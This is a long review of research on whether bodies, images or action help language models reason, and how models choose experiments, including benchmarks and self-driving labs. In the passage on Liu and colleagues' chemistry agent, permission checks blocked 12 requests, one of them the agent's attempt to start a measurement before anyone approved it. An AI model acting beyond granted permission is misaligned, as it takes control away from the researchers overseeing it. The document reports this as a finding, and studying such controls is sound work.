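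The two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well. Their error differed by less than 0.13% in every comparison, and by 0.006% on average. Their scores on 15 general language tests were also close. The images did help predict the words that accompanied them, partly because it is easier to guess a caption while looking at the picture. This advantage became about 1.8 times as large with every tenfold increase in computing.

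The more interesting gains were on spatial problems posed entirely in words. The largest model trained with images did better for much of its training at working out where things are, finding a route and planning a sequence of moves. Its advantage was less consistent on geometry and physical common sense. The matched model was trained on the same text, so the gains came from something learned from the images.

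The general benefit of images for language disappears as the amount of training text grows, at least up to this scale, but a narrower benefit for spatial reasoning remains. This is the best evidence so far that adding a sense can improve a model's understanding of text. The models were trained on pictures from the web and controlled nothing, so the result isn't evidence that a body would help. They were also small by the standards of late 2026, and the curves that Wu and colleagues fitted don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

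Knowledge seems to pass more easily from text to vision than the other way. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding text to a fixed amount of visual data steadily improved every measure of visual understanding and the quality of the pictures the models generated. Training models to generate pictures did little for their other abilities.

### Simulated housework and the weight of things

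Jiannan Xiang and colleagues (2023) used simulated action instead of pictures in *Language Models Meet World Models*. They worked with VirtualHome, a household simulator in which a program can make a figure open a fridge or carry a plate to the table. They used a search program to find sequences of actions that achieved a goal, such as setting the table, and also recorded figures wandering about and moving things at random. They turned the records into text and trained language models to write plans, recognise activities, count objects and track where they had gone.

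Training a model on a narrow subject can damage what it already knows, so they added a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most to its earlier abilities. In simplified form, the quantity that training tries to minimise is:

L = L(new) + λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L(new) is the model's error on the household data, θᵢ is a parameter's current value and θᵢ* is its value before this training. Fᵢ estimates how much the model's earlier performance depends on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore keeps parameters that matter to the old abilities near their old values and barely restricts the rest.

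The trained models improved by 64% on average across 18 tasks, and models with up to 13 billion parameters matched or beat the much larger ChatGPT of the time on some of them. The penalty also largely preserved their ability to predict ordinary text. But many of the tasks resembled the training, and the language model never acted in the simulator. A search program and random wandering chose the actions, and the model was trained on written descriptions of the results. It gained no new sense either, so the likely explanation for the improvement is more and better data. People rarely write down that a cup is still in the kitchen after someone leaves without it, and the simulator can produce unlimited sentences like this.

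*Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on visual concepts, such as shape and material, and on concepts that people learn by handling things, such as temperature and mass. OPT-175B, a text-only model with 175 billion parameters, was right 85% of the time about what objects are made of, close to human accuracy, but it did no better than chance at judging which objects are heavier.

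Models trained on captioned images did about as well as people on concepts that people learn by handling things, even though the models had never lifted or touched anything. Pictures and captions evidently contain enough clues about which things are heavy or hot, so a machine doesn't always need a body to learn a concept that people learn through theirs.

Li and colleagues then transferred some of this knowledge into a text model by distillation, training one model to reproduce what another has learned. On this test, the improvement was about as large as that from using a model with 134 times as many parameters, roughly the ratio between 1.3 billion and 175 billion. The result doesn't show whether written sentences about weight and temperature would have worked as well. OPT-175B is also now an old model.

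### How engineers train a robot model

A vision-language-action model usually begins as an ordinary multimodal model, which can already recognise a cup and interpret the instruction "put the cup in the sink". Engineers then need examples of the task. Typically, a person operates a robot arm remotely while the system records the camera image, the instruction and the arm's movement several times a second. One demonstration of moving a cup may yield hundreds of records.

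Next, engineers have to express movements in a form the model can output. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, used the same tokens for movements as for text. It represented each movement with eight numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper and one for whether to stop. The engineers divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 steps. For example, if the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way, each step would be about 0.8 millimetres.

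Training then works as it does for text. The model receives the image and the instruction and predicts the eight numbers one after another, and training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded numbers more likely. The RT-2 team also mixed in captions and questions about images from the model's earlier training. When the robot is running, software converts the predicted numbers into a movement, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats. The largest version of RT-2 did this one to three times a second.

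That is too slow for folding a shirt, so many newer systems add a second, smaller network that produces a short sequence of smooth movement at once. This network starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a path for the arm, guided by what the main model has extracted from the image and the instruction.

In this kind of training, a person operates the robot by remote control, and the model learns to imitate the person's movements. The model takes control only afterwards. If the model improves, the cause could be the additional data or new information about joints and grippers, but not having chosen its own actions.

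### What robot training does to language

In early results, robot training made language models worse at answering written questions, though one might expect it to improve their answers if a body helped them understand the world. Danny Driess and colleagues at Google built PaLM-E in 2023 by connecting a language model to a vision network and training them on a mixture of robot tasks, captions and questions about images. The smallest version, with 12 billion parameters, lost about 87% of its earlier performance at generating language, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost about 4%.

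This is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training rewards the model for getting the new examples right, and nothing in those examples stops it from overwriting parameters it needs for something else. A larger model probably has more room to learn the new task without disturbing the old ones. PaLM-E did benefit from combining different kinds of data, but Driess and colleagues emphasised the benefit to the robot, which learned its tasks better when the model also trained on material from the web.

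Researchers often didn't check for an effect on language. Amin and Rayz (2024) reviewed the field in *Embodied Language Learning* and found that most projects used language to control robots. Some kept the language model's parameters fixed during robot training, which prevents it from forgetting but also from learning anything. The RT-2 team trained one version to reason in words before acting, but didn't test the full range of its language abilities afterwards. Amin and Rayz proposed that a model with a body should have to beat its bodiless version on tests of figurative language and physical reasoning, which would directly test whether the body helps it understand.

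Later work has mostly tried to reduce this forgetting. In *ChatVLA* (2025), Zhongyi Zhou and colleagues argued that the model still has some of the knowledge it seems to have forgotten. In their view, robot training disrupts the connection between images and words, and training on some image-and-text data can restore it. They taught the model to control the robot first and then brought back the image-and-text data. They also used separate parts of the network for movement and conversation, because the two tasks interfered with each other.

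In *Actions as Language* (2025), Asher Hancock and colleagues rewrote the robot movements in the training data as ordinary sentences, such as an instruction to move the hand slightly forward and down. A model that already writes sentences needs only small adjustments to produce these, so training is less likely to overwrite what it knows. In more than 800 trials with a real robot, the resulting model could carry out tasks while keeping most of its ability to answer questions about images.

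A third method, from the company Physical Intelligence, protects the main model from the additional network that produces smooth movements. That network starts untrained, and its early errors can damage the main model if training passes them back. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess and colleagues blocked this feedback. The main model still learned about movement by predicting simplified movements as tokens, and it continued to train on general image-and-text data. The robots learned faster and followed instructions better. This suggests that knowledge from the web was helping them, and that robot training without this protection had been damaging it.

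All three methods count as successful if the model keeps what it already knew. None of them shows that learning to move a robot arm made a model better at reading or reasoning in general.

Training on questions about physical scenes has had clearer benefits. Google DeepMind divides its robot software between a vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics, and an embodied-reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER. Gemini Robotics-ER points to objects in an image, plans the steps of a task and checks whether a step has worked, while other software controls the movements. According to the September 2025 report on version 1.5, Gemini Robotics-ER improved on tests of these skills while remaining strong on general tests of science, images and programming. Version 1.6, from April 2026, added the ability to read gauges and other instruments, which would be useful in a laboratory even without a robot arm.

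These improvements are real, but their cause is unclear because the developers changed both the base model and the training data between versions. A model could also learn to read a gauge from labelled photographs, and much of what the industry calls embodied reasoning is knowledge about pictures of physical scenes.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes a larger experiment that trained a model from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion tokens of other data, including video, captioned images and data about actions. Adding the visual data didn't make the model worse at predicting text, and after some further training it answered questions about images better than a model that had started from text alone. But the two models differed in both the amount and the kinds of data they were trained on, and the action data were only part of what was added, so the comparison can't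 show what the action data contributed.

### Steering and riding along

Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney (2021) repeated the kitten experiment with neural networks in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Two networks learned to play Atari video games from the same frames, moves and scores, but only one of them chose the moves. The passive network usually played far worse.

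The passive network did worse because it couldn't act on its mistakes and see the results. Suppose it wrongly rates jumping into a pit as a good move. The active network rarely jumps into pits, so the shared experience contains little to correct the mistake. If the passive network had been playing, it would have jumped, lost and learned from the loss. Letting it play for even a modest share of the time closed much of the gap between the two networks.

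This is good evidence that control can matter when the amount and kind of data are the same. Lampinen and colleagues found that an agent can learn to experiment without acting during training, which seems to conflict with this result. But their agent imitated a flawless expert and could run its own experiments when given a new system, while the passive game player had to work out good moves from the record of a partner that was still learning. The Atari networks also had no language, and the experiment tested how well they played, not what they understood.

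Robot models have also begun to learn from their own attempts. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that practised tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, learning from its successes and failures and from people who stepped in to correct it. This more than doubled the rate at which it completed some of the hardest tasks. Practice gave the model more data as well as control, so control alone may not explain the improvement. The company also tested how well the model handled objects, not how well it understood language.

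An experiment with three copies of one language model could test whether improvements come from controlling a body, from sensory data or from more training data of any kind. The first copy would control a robot arm and choose what to push, lift and drop. The second would train on recordings of everything the first copy saw and did, and the third would train on written descriptions of the same events. All three copies and the original model would then answer written questions about new objects. If the first copy did better than the second, control would explain the difference. If the second did better than the third, sensory data would explain it. If the third did better than the original model, the improvement would come from more data.

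None of the experiments above makes all these comparisons. *More Than Seeing* isolates the new sense, and the Atari experiment isolates control but doesn't involve language. A simulator would make the full experiment much cheaper, since one program could supply the robot, the recordings and the descriptions. But most simulators simplify their physics and leave out sound and touch, as Amin and Rayz point out, so the copy with the arm would miss much of what people learn by picking things up.

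## Tests of whether models choose informative experiments

A model with a robot arm would still have to choose which experiments to run. If it chose poorly, it would waste materials and learn little. Researchers can test without a robot how well a model chooses experiments, by letting it pick them in a game, a simulation or an archive of real results.

### What makes an experiment informative

An experiment is informative if the explanations under consideration predict different results. Suppose a protein solution has turned cloudy, and a chemist thinks cold and contaminated salt are equally likely causes. She would learn nothing by making another batch with the same salt in the same cold room, because both explanations predict another cloudy solution. She would learn more by warming the solution, which will probably clear if cold is the cause and stay cloudy if the salt is.

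Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If P(h) is the probability of explanation h, the uncertainty is:

H = −Σ P(h) × log₂ P(h)

Two equally likely explanations give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of an experiment e is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain once the result y is known:

Gain(e) = H − Σ P(y | e) × H(after y)

Suppose warming clears the solution 90% of the time if cold is the cause and 10% of the time if the salt is. Either result would leave the chemist 90% sure of one explanation, with 0.47 bits of uncertainty remaining, so she expects to gain 0.53 bits. If the two figures were 60% and 40%, she would expect to gain only 0.03 bits. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026), a paper on agents that play puzzle games, credits David MacKay with introducing such measures for learners that choose their own data.

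In practice, time matters too, and a test that gains 0.3 bits in an hour may be better than one that gains 0.5 bits in a week. The formula also compares only the explanations the chemist has listed. If the real cause is a drift in acidity that she never considered, she may warm the solution, see no change and confidently blame the salt.

People often prefer to test a guess with examples that fit it. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects that the numbers must go up by two might propose 6, 8, 10 and hear "yes", but the answer would be "yes" under either rule. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would distinguish the two rules, because it fits only the real one.

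Only six participants got the rule right on their first attempt. On average, those six proposed 1.79 sets of numbers that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, while the others proposed 0.24. Later researchers pointed out that tests that fit the guess can also be informative. If the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "up by two", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so testing it shows that the guess is wrong.

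Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a version of this game and found the same habit. The six models that reasoned at length before answering found the rule in 42% of games on average. The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had devised for people. One was to propose the opposite of the last example in some respect, and the other was to look for two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. With these instructions, the models' success rate rose to 56%. The models were older ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But neither instruction contained any information about the hidden rule, so the result matters for biology too.

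### Simple machines, puzzle games and simulated laboratories

Psychologists also study how people explore a machine that switches on when the right objects are placed on it, the kind of puzzle Samiei and colleagues used. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) lists eleven possible rules for which of three objects switch the machine on. Under seven of them, any one of the right objects is enough, while the other four require two or three particular objects together.

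A child who puts all three objects on the machine learns nothing, because it would switch on under all eleven possibilities. With one object alone, it would switch on under four of them and stay off under the other seven. If all eleven are equally likely, this test gives the child 0.95 bits of information, close to the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no result. No strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than four tests, because three yes-or-no results can distinguish only eight possibilities.

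According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 study found that early language model agents exploring such machines reliably recognised rules where one object was enough but missed rules that needed several together. Adults have the same bias, while young children explore with fewer assumptions. The weakness doesn't seem to be permanent, since GPT-5 did well on the harder rule in the experiment by Samiei and colleagues.

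ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from March 2026, requires much more exploration. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover even the goal by acting and watching what changes. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model's score on a level depends on the number of actions it takes. If a good human player needs h actions and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)², capped at a small bonus for beating the human. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%, so trying everything leads to a low score. Reasoning between actions doesn't affect the score.

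When the games came out, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup, it scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to two reviews by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both November 2026).

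The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to save. The adapted one also preserves its reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of these settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had scored 7.8% in the official test, where the software discarded its reasoning after every action, according to the news site The Decoder. ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for all models, without any company's special settings, keeps the comparison fair.

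The adapted score is more relevant to whether a model can choose good experiments, because scientists normally remember why they ran their earlier ones. Preserving a model's reasoning also gives it no information about the games, unlike some of the software that people wrote specially for them. At launch, one such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

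The games involve some physical ideas, such as gravity and bouncing, and a model with no body learned to play them at least as efficiently as people with a lifetime of physical experience. This is good evidence that a model can investigate an unfamiliar system by acting on it. But the games offer three advantages that biologists lack: they always respond in the same clear way, each action takes almost no time or effort, and the designers kept only games that at least two of ten people could finish.

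Simulated laboratories come closer to scientists' work. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (2025) introduced SciGym, which turns biologists' mathematical models of living systems into simulations that an agent can experiment on. Six language models attempted 137 small systems. The stronger models did better, but all six did markedly worse as the systems became more complex. Those scores are from mid-2025, before most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3, so they are poor evidence about current models. The simulator also simplifies the biology and restricts the experiments an agent can try.

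Newer tests are designed to stop models from relying on remembered answers. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes tests in which a model starts with no data, can run only a limited number of experiments and must work out a hidden mechanism that it can't identify from a textbook. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) uses measurements from published laboratory experiments instead of a simulation, and grades what an agent discovers separately from what it learns.

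### A researcher that never touches the code

In machine-learning research, an experiment usually means training a model in a new way and measuring how well it does. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested which models design such experiments best. The model under test, the Researcher, described each experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, wrote the program, ran it and sent back a report. The Researcher couldn't run experiments itself or see the Coder's program. The Coder was Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, so a Researcher couldn't score higher by being a better programmer.

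Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and had them work through the same Coder. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Everyone had 40 hours on one graphics processor, running one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much of that time a Researcher needed to reach a given score. If the best expert took 40 hours and a model reached the same score in 20, the model would be twice as efficient.

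On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task. This estimate is very uncertain because there were only eight tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, had doubled only about every 15 months.

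In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, a weakness that would matter in a laboratory. The strongest people began by repeating the same run to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The model also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. The models produced no radically new methods. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component without precedent in the literature, though none of the experts' submissions did either.

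Opus 4.8 also did both jobs in one test, writing and running its own programs. Its efficiency was 0.80 times that of the experts when it worked alone and 0.84 times when it worked through the Coder. The difference is well within the margin of error, so doing the work itself gave it no detectable advantage. Working through the Coder is the same arrangement as a scientist directing an assistant, and the result supports the view that an agent can choose experiments well without carrying them out.

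The assistant in this case was unusually good, though. The Coder could follow a written description exactly, and the Researcher could watch the measurements arrive as the program ran. Programs also have no smell or texture that a report could omit. The tasks had a clear score that could be computed in less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

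TasteVal also starts from a problem that somebody else has chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a skill closer to choosing problems by having models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

### Decisions from real laboratory records

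Gamow Labs, a biology company, built LabBench from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories; an older multiple-choice test has nearly the same name. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) describes 20 tasks. In each, the model gets the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, and has to commit to a next step. Graders then check its answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

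GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Three other models met between 18% and 30%. The models did best at identifying what something was, such as what a measurement represented, and met 47% of those criteria. They met 21% of the criteria that required choosing, committing or ranking. No model met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, a compound that kills cells had strongly activated the NF-κB signalling pathway within 15 minutes. Nobody had tested whether the pathway helped kill the cells or merely switched on at the same time. Four of the five models designed a suitable test but ranked it second. In another task, the models chose between two ways of cutting DNA into fragments. All five preferred the method that produced the larger typical fragment and overlooked a broad shoulder in its graph, which came from DNA that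 the enzyme had failed to cut.

Reilly and colleagues suspected that the models had the knowledge to do better. They took five central decisions that every model had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing GPT-6 Astra towards evidence it already had. With these hints, it got all five right. For the NF-κB task, the sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", and the model went from meeting 4 of 20 criteria to 15. For the DNA task, the sentence advised considering the whole range of fragment sizes. The model then made the same choice as the laboratory, but its total score rose only from 35% to 40%.

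The evidence is thin. Each model attempted each of the 20 tasks once, and the hints were tried on only one model, once per task. Luck might explain one of the five reversals, but is unlikely to explain all of them. Gamow Labs had also reworked any task that a model solved too easily, so the scores don't measure how often models choose badly in everyday laboratory work. The company has a commercial interest in the result, because it offers to produce similar tasks at scale for partners.

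*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026), a larger test from November, had similar results. Its 52 tasks are built from laboratory records in the physical sciences, the life sciences and engineering. The model being tested can propose its own experiments, and a second model returns readings from the laboratory's records or estimates from programs fitted to them. Each experiment uses up part of a budget. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45 out of 100, under a rule that a report scores zero if it misses any essential point.

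Wan and Zhu traced 16 failures of Claude Opus 5.5 to their causes. Twelve came from poor decisions about experiments, and in seven of those, the model accepted an explanation without running a test that could have distinguished it from the alternatives. Wason's participants made the same mistake. A shortage of experiments was rarely the problem, since only 8 of the model's 21 failed runs used nearly all their budget, and doubling the budget turned only two failures into passes.

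### What the models lack in biology

A difference in scoring could explain part of why models appear to beat experts at designing machine learning experiments but do badly at designing biology experiments. TasteVal compares models with people who attempted the same tasks, while LabBench compares them with what one laboratory decided. Biologists from other laboratories might disagree with some of those decisions, and the laboratory itself may have been wrong.

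If the gap is real, missing bodily experience is one possible cause. The best support for this is a failure in TwinLab-Bench, where a chemical test of sugar in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and decided they were fine. It never tested the step that transferred one microlitre of sample, which delivered only about 70% of that volume. Someone who had often pipetted such tiny drops and seen some of the liquid cling to the tip might have suspected that step at once. But a written warning about small volumes could have prompted the same check.

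Most of the failures in LabBench have less to do with lacking a body. The models had the NF-κB measurements and the graph of fragment sizes in their files, and a human expert would have used the same files. An expert may notice the shoulder in the graph because uncut DNA once ruined her experiment. A model could get this experience of consequences from records or from the results of its own proposals, without feeling anything.

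Another possible explanation is that such records are scarce. Scientific papers mostly describe the experiments people ran, and seldom mention the ones they rejected or why. Models could therefore learn from papers what a measurement means but still have few examples of how to choose the next one. Machine-learning papers have the same omissions, but a model can practise machine-learning research by running a program and getting a score within minutes or hours, while it may take weeks to find out whether a decision about cells was right.

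The effect of the hints supports a third explanation, that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. Reilly and colleagues point out that the hints added no biological information. The hints also added no sensory experience, so a body was not necessary, at least for those five decisions. The instructions that helped models in Wason's game worked similarly, by changing how the models searched for a test.

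But the people who wrote the LabBench hints knew the answers. Telling a model to look at the whole graph spares it from working out which details matter, and that may be much of what an expert learns at the bench. The sentence about causes and bystanders is more general, and a researcher could add it to every task without knowing what the laboratory decided. If scores then rose on all the tasks, the likely explanation would be that models have the knowledge but fail to use it, and a standing instruction would be a far cheaper remedy than a robot.

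Testing the value of bodily experience would take a different comparison. Bench biologists could attempt the same 20 tasks as computational biologists who know the same literature but have rarely done lab work. If the bench biologists chose better experiments, practical experience would explain some of the difference, but the comparison couldn't separate what they felt with their hands from what they learned by watching experiments fail.

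## Experiments carried out by machines under a model's direction

A language model can choose experiments for a self-driving laboratory, where pumps, ovens, robot arms and detectors carry them out. Chemists had such laboratories before language models could help with them, and used conventional optimisation programs to choose the experiments.

In December 2023, Daniil Boiko, Gabe Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system that used GPT-4 to plan and direct chemistry experiments. The model searched the web, read the manuals of laboratory devices and wrote the programs that ran them. The researchers asked it to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms. It planned both and had a liquid-handling robot mix the ingredients, and chemical analysis found the intended products. When the model used the wrong command for the heating device, it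 looked up the right one in the manual. People moved the sample plates between devices but made none of the decisions.

### From a proposal to a result

Most of these laboratories repeat the same few steps. In one example, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks set out to make a protein more cheaply without using living cells. The method mixes DNA for the protein with energy sources, salts and lysate, which is the contents of broken-open bacteria, including their machinery for making proteins. It is hard to find the right amount of each ingredient.

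In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that GPT-5 started each round by designing plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures, with four wells for each, plus standards and controls. A program then checked that the controls were there and that the machines could dispense the volumes. This ruled out experiments that no robot could carry out. Other software translated the design into commands for each machine.

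Each machine stood on its own cart, and robot arms and a track moved the plates between them. The machines dispensed the ingredients, incubated the plates for about 20 hours and measured the brightness of each well. The protein glows green, so brighter wells had made more of it. The laboratory sent the measurements back to GPT-5 as a data file. The model then wrote a notebook entry about trends and puzzling results and designed the next plates.

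A machine may be able to run an experiment that the model has no permission to run. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues describe an agent that can request measurements on a chemistry instrument but can't control it directly. Software first checks that a researcher has approved the series of experiments and switched the agent on. It also checks that the request stays within the agreed number of measurements, that the method is on an approved list and that the instrument is free. In one series, these checks blocked or delayed 12 requests, including an attempt to start a measurement before anyone had given permission. The checks don't cover chemical hazards, so a dangerous mixture could pass all of them.

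The last step, returning the data, can also require judgement. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026) had a fixed program extract a number from each measured spectrum, while a language model looked for results that seemed unreliable. The model kept 183 values as they were and examined 20 problem cases. It obtained values for 16 by adjusting the program's settings within limits, and reported no value for the other four because their spectra didn't support one.

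### Cheaper protein in six rounds

GPT-5 and Ginkgo's laboratory went through the cycle six times. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, while Smith and colleagues report 29,527 on 480. The cost of a gram of protein fell 40%, from $698, the lowest previously published figure, to $422. A litre of the new mixture cost about 23% less than the old one and produced 27% more protein.

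GPT-5 designed the first round without seeing any example recipes or results. It later suggested so many extra ingredients that the staff asked it to rank them, and they bought the ones that were on sale. Several of these were in the best recipes. GPT-5 had also proposed some of the cheap ingredients used to set the previous record before anyone showed it the paper describing them.

Besides loading and unloading the machines, people found and fixed the physical causes of a problem that the model had reported from the data. The model wrote in early notebook entries that wells with identical contents were giving very different results, with a typical variation of more than 40%. Staff tested the ingredients by hand for solids that had fallen out of solution. They diluted some ingredients so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and made another more alkaline so that it stayed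 dissolved. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

After the third round, the staff switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the lysate. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper by the previous record holders. Results improved sharply in the next round, but because these changes came together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model's recipes. The 40% figure doesn't isolate the recipes' effect either, because it compares the new recipe with the previous record holders' published results. A fairer test would run the old recipe with the new DNA and lysate.

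The record of $422 also came from tests done by hand. Staff retested the best mixtures in 2-millilitre tubes, which let in more oxygen than the small wells of the robots' 384-well plates. In the plates, the $422 recipe made about a tenth as much protein per litre. Another recipe cost slightly more, at $430 per gram in tubes, but made more than twice as much protein in the plates as the cheapest one.

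OpenAI acknowledges that it tested only one protein and one lysate system, and that the work needed experienced people to handle ingredients and improve the procedure. A recipe tuned for a glowing protein may work less well for one that folds differently. Other groups had already used machine learning on this problem, and a conventional program might also have found cheaper recipes if it had tens of thousands of wells to test them in. The project is good evidence that a language model can direct a long series of real experiments remotely, but weaker evidence that it does so better than other software.

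### When the laboratory misjudges its own results

Ginkgo's machines had an easy quantity to measure. The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has the harder task of identifying the solid it has made. Its robots mix powders, bake them and scan the product with X-rays. In 2023, its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days.

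Outside researchers doubted that the materials were new and that the data supported the claims. The chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues argued in 2024 that many of the products were probably known compounds. A crystal gives a characteristic pattern of X-ray peaks, which software compares with the pattern predicted for the target. But a compound in which two metals alternate regularly can give nearly the same pattern as one in which they are mixed at random across the same positions. The critics thought the laboratory had made known, disordered compounds instead of the new, ordered ones it had predicted. *Nature* later published a correction, as Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*.

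A better body would not have prevented this mistake, because the robots had made and scanned the powders and the error was in interpreting the scans. The critics could find it from the published data, without handling a sample. The laboratory needed a sceptical chemist to check the interpretation, or software that considered the same alternatives as such a chemist would.

The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the process stops and a graduate student gets an alert. The student can log in remotely, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

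Like a model, the student in bed can't reach into the rack and depends on the cameras and whatever the robots can do. If the student clears a jam that the software couldn't, the difference must come from knowledge or judgement. The student may have learned what a jammed rack looks like by working in that room, so a body could still have helped earlier, but the repair itself doesn't require one. A spill is more likely to need someone to come in and clean it up.

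### Proteins that other laboratories tested

Having someone else test the results can also guard against the A-Lab's problem. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed small proteins meant to attach to target proteins, which is how many medicines work. Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they attached.

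Claude chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran existing specialist programs to generate candidate designs, and selected which ones to send. After writing the instructions, the staff only approved requests such as network access, kept the computers running and ordered the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that attached. The success rate ranged from 23% to 35%, depending on the model and how it worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical.

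The typical rate comes from other people's projects, often with different targets and less computing power, so the comparison is rough. A competition to design proteins for a target called RBX1 provides a closer comparison. There, 40% of the designs from one of Claude's setups attached to the target, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' entries. All 90 of Claude's designs for another target, maltose-binding protein, failed.

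Most of the designs Claude selected as promising did not work, and only laboratory tests revealed which ones. So the experiments were essential, but Claude did not need to carry them out. It also did not learn from them, because the companies tested everything after the design work was finished. A human designer would have had little physical advantage on this task, because proteins are far too small to feel and experts also know them through instruments and computer models.

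### Choosing which sample to measure next

Liu and colleagues' agent did learn from each result before choosing the next measurement. It ran on Claude Opus 5 and studied a reaction that turns a simple chemical into a dye. Chemists had prepared 28 wells, with six oxidants at four strengths each and four controls. The agent's instrument separated the contents of a well, weighed the molecules and measured how much light they absorbed. Each measurement, or injection, took about 15 minutes.

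The agent judged the oxidants by looking for the dye itself. Some oxidants used up nearly all the starting material while making little dye, so looking only at what had disappeared would have led it to pick the wrong one. It correctly found that potassium permanganate at the highest strength worked best. Three chemists agreed with its identification of the dye, and a separately made sample of the compound gave the same signals. This was a stronger check than the A-Lab's, which compared a pattern with a prediction.

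During the live run, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher. It also flagged that the sample had probably failed to transfer in two wells. Further attempts produced no usable data, and the agent could not open the instrument to look inside.

The operator had told the agent to measure every well, so the live run couldn't show whether it was good at choosing which wells to measure. Liu and colleagues tested this afterwards by replaying the stored data through a simulated instrument, which released a well's result only when the agent selected that well. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. Measuring the 28 wells in random order would take 14.5 injections on average to reach it. With a limit of four injections, the agent found the best well in two runs out of three, and with eight or more it always did.

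If each injection takes 15 minutes, the agent would save nearly two hours compared with measuring the wells in random order. It spent 10 to 24 minutes reasoning in most of these runs. But when it had enough injections to measure the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st injection. This was a single run, so it may not be typical.

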